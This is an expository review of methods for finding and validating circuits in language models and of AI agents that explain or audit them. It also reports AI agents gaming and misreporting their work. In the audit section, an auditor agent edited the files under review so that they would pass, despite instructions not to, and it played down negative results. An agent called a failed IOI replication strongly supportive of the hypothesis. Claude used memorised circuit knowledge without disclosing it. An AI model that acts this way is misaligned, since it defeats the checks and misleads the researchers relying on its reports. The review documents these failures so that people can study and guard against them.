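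#### When validation picks the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often choosing a circuit by its validation score leads to the wrong choice. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same search method had found for the same task. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts and tested it on 100 others, measuring how often its answer was right or, on most tasks, matched the full model's. Depending on the search method, the circuit with the better validation score did worse on the test prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

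Chance differences between the two sets of prompts can explain only some of these reversals, because the two scores also measure different things. Whether a shift in probability changes the answer depends on how close the options were, not just on the size of the shift. Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to ablation itself, which gives the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 reversals disappeared. They had chosen those 100 cases because they were persistent, so the figure does not apply to reversals in general.

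The type of ablation strongly affected how often validation selected the worse circuit. Geng and colleagues also made candidates by swapping random components in and out of the published greater-than circuit. Validation with resampling selected the worse of two candidates in 4.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 1.2 points on the final test, compared with 53.4% of pairs and a loss of 25.5 points for zero ablation. The final test also used resampling, which favours validation by resampling, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to that match alone.

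#### New wording and more than one survivor

Held-out prompts from the same template can reveal that a circuit's score was due to chance, but they can't show whether the circuit works on other wordings. When a circuit does worse on a new version of its task, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measures the loss in two ways. One compares the circuit's faithfulness on the new version with its faithfulness on the original, and the other compares it with the faithfulness of a circuit found on the new version. Suppose a circuit found on version A has a faithfulness of 0.90 on A and 0.60 on B. By the first measure, it has lost 0.30. But if a circuit found on B reaches only 0.65 on B, the loss by the second measure is just 0.05. The large loss then mostly reflects how hard it is to find a faithful circuit for B, and is poor evidence that the model uses a different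 mechanism there.

Several different circuits for the same task may also pass the tests. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a search to return many different sufficient circuits for one task, counting only those that fail when any single component is removed. They froze the circuits before testing them on new questions. For three exam subjects in Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 476 heads and MLP blocks, they found 14, 10 and 8 circuits, typically of about 50 to 70 components. The 14 circuits for the first subject used 189 components in total, only 7 of which appeared in every circuit. A researcher who stopped at the first one would have reported it as the circuit for that subject.

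### HYVE: an agent that explains a given circuit

Automated search has made the first step of the loop, finding a circuit, fast. The later steps still take people a long time, and researchers have begun to give them to AI agents, language models that can run code, read the results and decide what to do next. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such agent, HYVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"). HYVE is given a circuit, along with examples of the studied model's inputs and outputs, and has to work out what each component does.

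HYVE takes the components one at a time. It first plans and runs an observation, such as inspecting where a head attends. It then proposes a role, designs an intervention to test it, writes the code, and decides whether the result supports the role. HYVE adds a refuted hypothesis to the prompt for the next attempt. After three failed rounds, it moves on and keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation.

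Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 planted circuits from InterpBench, with 163 components in all. HYVE had to give each component one of five role tags and a description, and to describe each circuit's task. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with those of human raters on a sample.

| Model running HYVE | Correct role tags | Correct task descriptions | Task descriptions without validation | Code that ran without error |
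|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 65% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 24% | 62% |

The role-tag scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same tag and always choosing it would score 44%. The written descriptions of components are harder to guess, and they earned at most 59% of the available marks.

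Removing the validation step lowered task accuracy for all four models, though Qwen's loss was only about one circuit out of 84. The models also had different weaknesses. For a sample of 17 components, human raters scored each planned experiment from 0 to 2 on how well it would test its hypothesis. GPT-5.4's plans scored highest, averaging 1.71, but only 52% of its code ran without error. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans averaged 1.24.

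The agent's validation plan for a circuit that labels spam keywords was weak. The agent proposed that an MLP block combined information from earlier words. To test this, it planned to patch the block at the spam words and ablate one neuron, expecting performance to drop. But performance would drop whether or not the block used earlier words, so the experiment could not test that claim.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed steps. It ran a causal test in 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and in the other 4 inferred the task from the examples without loading the model under study. Even so, it described the task correctly 77% of the time, as often as HYVE did with the same underlying model, so a correct description does not show that an agent ran a causal test.

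#### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Planted circuits are small and orderly, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a published circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They gave it ten components, some of them decoys in a sense: these seem to promote the answer when researchers convert their outputs directly into token scores, but ablating them has little effect. Human raters judged the descriptions:

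| Model running HYVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best task descriptions on the planted circuits but did worst here, mainly because it treated components that correlate with the answer as causes of it. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that success on planted circuits may not carry over.

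### Comparing an agent with experts

Haklay and colleagues built a similar agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those of human experts. This agent is also given the circuit and has to explain it. The six test cases came from published studies and ranged from 8 heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in Llama-7B. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds, reading attention patterns, patching activations and writing new prompts. Another language model then judged which of the experts' descriptions each explanation matched.

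The agent came fairly close to the experts, but so did a much simpler baseline in which the same model wrote its explanations in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results. On this measure, letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently help.

Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison. When they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads from memory, including all three Name Mover Heads and all four S-Inhibition Heads. It also listed heads 1.4 and 2.2 as Duplicate Token Heads, which Wang and colleagues had not done. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognised the task. For other circuits, it could sometimes guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

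To test whether the agent was using its experiments at all, they mixed the results with shuffled copies. Accuracy on IOI fell sharply once more than 70% of the mix was shuffled, so the agent was not working purely from memory. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was filling the gaps from memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

The experts were not always a reliable standard either. The mismatch in the Pythia head, which fitted its "previous-token" label in only 42% of samples, was found because the agent's experiments did not consistently support the label. If the agent had been scored against the experts, that disagreement would have counted as its error.

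#### Swapping heads

These problems led Haklay and colleagues to their head-swapping test, which scores a grouping by whether its heads are interchangeable and needs no expert answer. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (query and key, or QK) separately from those that determine what it copies (output and value, or OV). Each time they ran 40 prompts and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. The distance between the two heads is the average:

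$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(D_{QK}+D_{OV}\right)$$

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the probabilities don't change. Each head then gets a silhouette score, which compares its average distance *a* to the other heads in its own group with its average distance *b* to the heads in the nearest other group:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.16, the score is 0.375.

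On the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the agent's groupings scored 0.03 on average and the one-pass baseline's scored −0.08. Both scores are well above the −0.28 for random groups and below the experts' 0.21. On four of the five circuits tested, groupings that scored better also tended to agree more with the experts'. The test therefore seems to measure something real, and a researcher can use it to choose between repeated runs of an agent. But it checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still describe every group incorrectly.

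### Agents that also locate components

Newer systems have also started to do the first step. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges one at a time, with a reward for keeping the circuit faithful. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found circuits for behaviours it had not seen, without a fresh search for each. Because the reward is for sufficiency, a user still has to test necessity separately. *MechRL* also does not explain what the circuit's parts do.

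Other systems begin with attribution graphs, which usually contain too many features or neurons to read one by one. *ADAG* (2026) traces a graph, groups its neurons and describes the groups without human help. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to group the features. On questions that require an intermediate step, it recovered a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also had it annotate 1,000 graphs and used another model to flag the ones a person should look at. These groupings are hypotheses that still need to be tested by intervening in the original model.

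*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the loop, using separate agents to propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise. In one case study, the agents investigated how Pythia-1B handles false beliefs. If the prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should still answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes.

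Mechanist ranked the heads by their importance to each kind of question and then set the top ones to zero. Removing head 4.1 lowered accuracy on what James believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the facts was still 0.71. Removing three other heads lowered accuracy on the facts from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on James's beliefs to 1.00. Prediction error on ordinary text barely changed, and removing random heads had little effect. This double dissociation is better evidence of specificity than many published circuits have, but it is evidence only of necessity. The reported tests do not include running the selected heads without the rest, which would test sufficiency. The perfect score on beliefs may also mean that the damaged model repeated whatever the prompt had said about James.

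The same researchers gave Mechanist and two other systems the central claims of 16 interpretability papers and asked them to test those claims without access to the papers. Human experts scored Mechanist between 83% and 92% on its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. Mechanist can run unattended, but its developers recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success.

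#### Misread measurements

Stronger models are still weak at interpreting results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the related task of finding the one feature, out of 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder, that best represented a concept such as "Portuguese text". The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that responded to the concept and not to similar texts, close to the 98.9 scored by features that experts chose. When the evaluators amplified the chosen feature to see whether the model would produce the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

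Some of the agents' experiments were very good. While looking for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 tested its candidate on the phrases "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter" and rejected it because it responded to both. On Portuguese, the same model wrote a sensible set of matched sentences but then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). Results on the agents' own test sentences also predicted poorly how features would respond to new ones. Three agents chose features that did not respond to some ordinary Portuguese sentences in the held-out set and did respond to irrelevant English text.

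### Audits that run the code

A reader of a circuit paper normally sees only the write-up. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads the write-up and runs the code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, repeats the experiments without access to the original report, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects: ten attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, ten open-ended studies by AI agents, and ten repositories written by people.

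Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of the failures were ordinary software problems, such as missing files, but others affected the conclusions. In a replication of the IOI study, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the AI agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result. In a study of unanswerable questions, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. In a third project, the code computed its main measure on an undisclosed subset, the first 20 examples, which gave 0.66, while the full set gave 0.72.

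Human experts who used the same checklist found 87 problems. The auditing agent found 67 of those and 51 that the experts had missed, mostly in reproducibility and generalisation, which take people the longest to check. The experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent usually took less than 30 minutes to audit work by other agents. The agent's agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it.

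The 20 problems that only the experts found tended to involve interpretation. In one, a report presented a neuron's effect on translation as if it were an average over all the tasks studied. In early runs, the auditor sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to, and it sometimes played down negative results. Bai and colleagues restricted the auditor's access to the files and had a second agent check its replications. The counts are rough because the study had one expert per project, and all the experts were also authors on the paper.

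### Who should do what

Agents are already useful for the laborious parts of the loop. They can run searches at many sizes, repeat them on new samples, propose roles for components, write the code for interventions and rerun other people's experiments. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied their own search method, AI agents reformatted and debugged code and ran the experiments. The researchers supplied the idea, designed the experiments, approved each run and interpreted the results. A script regenerates every number in their paper from the saved outputs, so an auditor can check the figures against those outputs.

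For now, people should make the decisions that determine what a result means, including choosing the behaviour, corrupted prompts, baseline and pass marks, and judging whether a proposed experiment could refute its hypothesis. That judgement matters because, in the spam example, the "validated" role would have been untested even if the code had run perfectly. People also need to read the measurements behind an agent's conclusion, since agents have called a failed replication a success and chosen an English feature for Portuguese.

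It is better to build some safeguards into the software than to rely on instructions. An agent should have no access to the held-out prompts and no permission to edit the files it audits. The software can block a role from being marked as validated until an intervention has run to completion, which would have caught the 16 cases in which Claude Code skipped the causal test. It can also label the hypotheses that HYVE keeps after three failed rounds, so that nobody mistakes them for findings.
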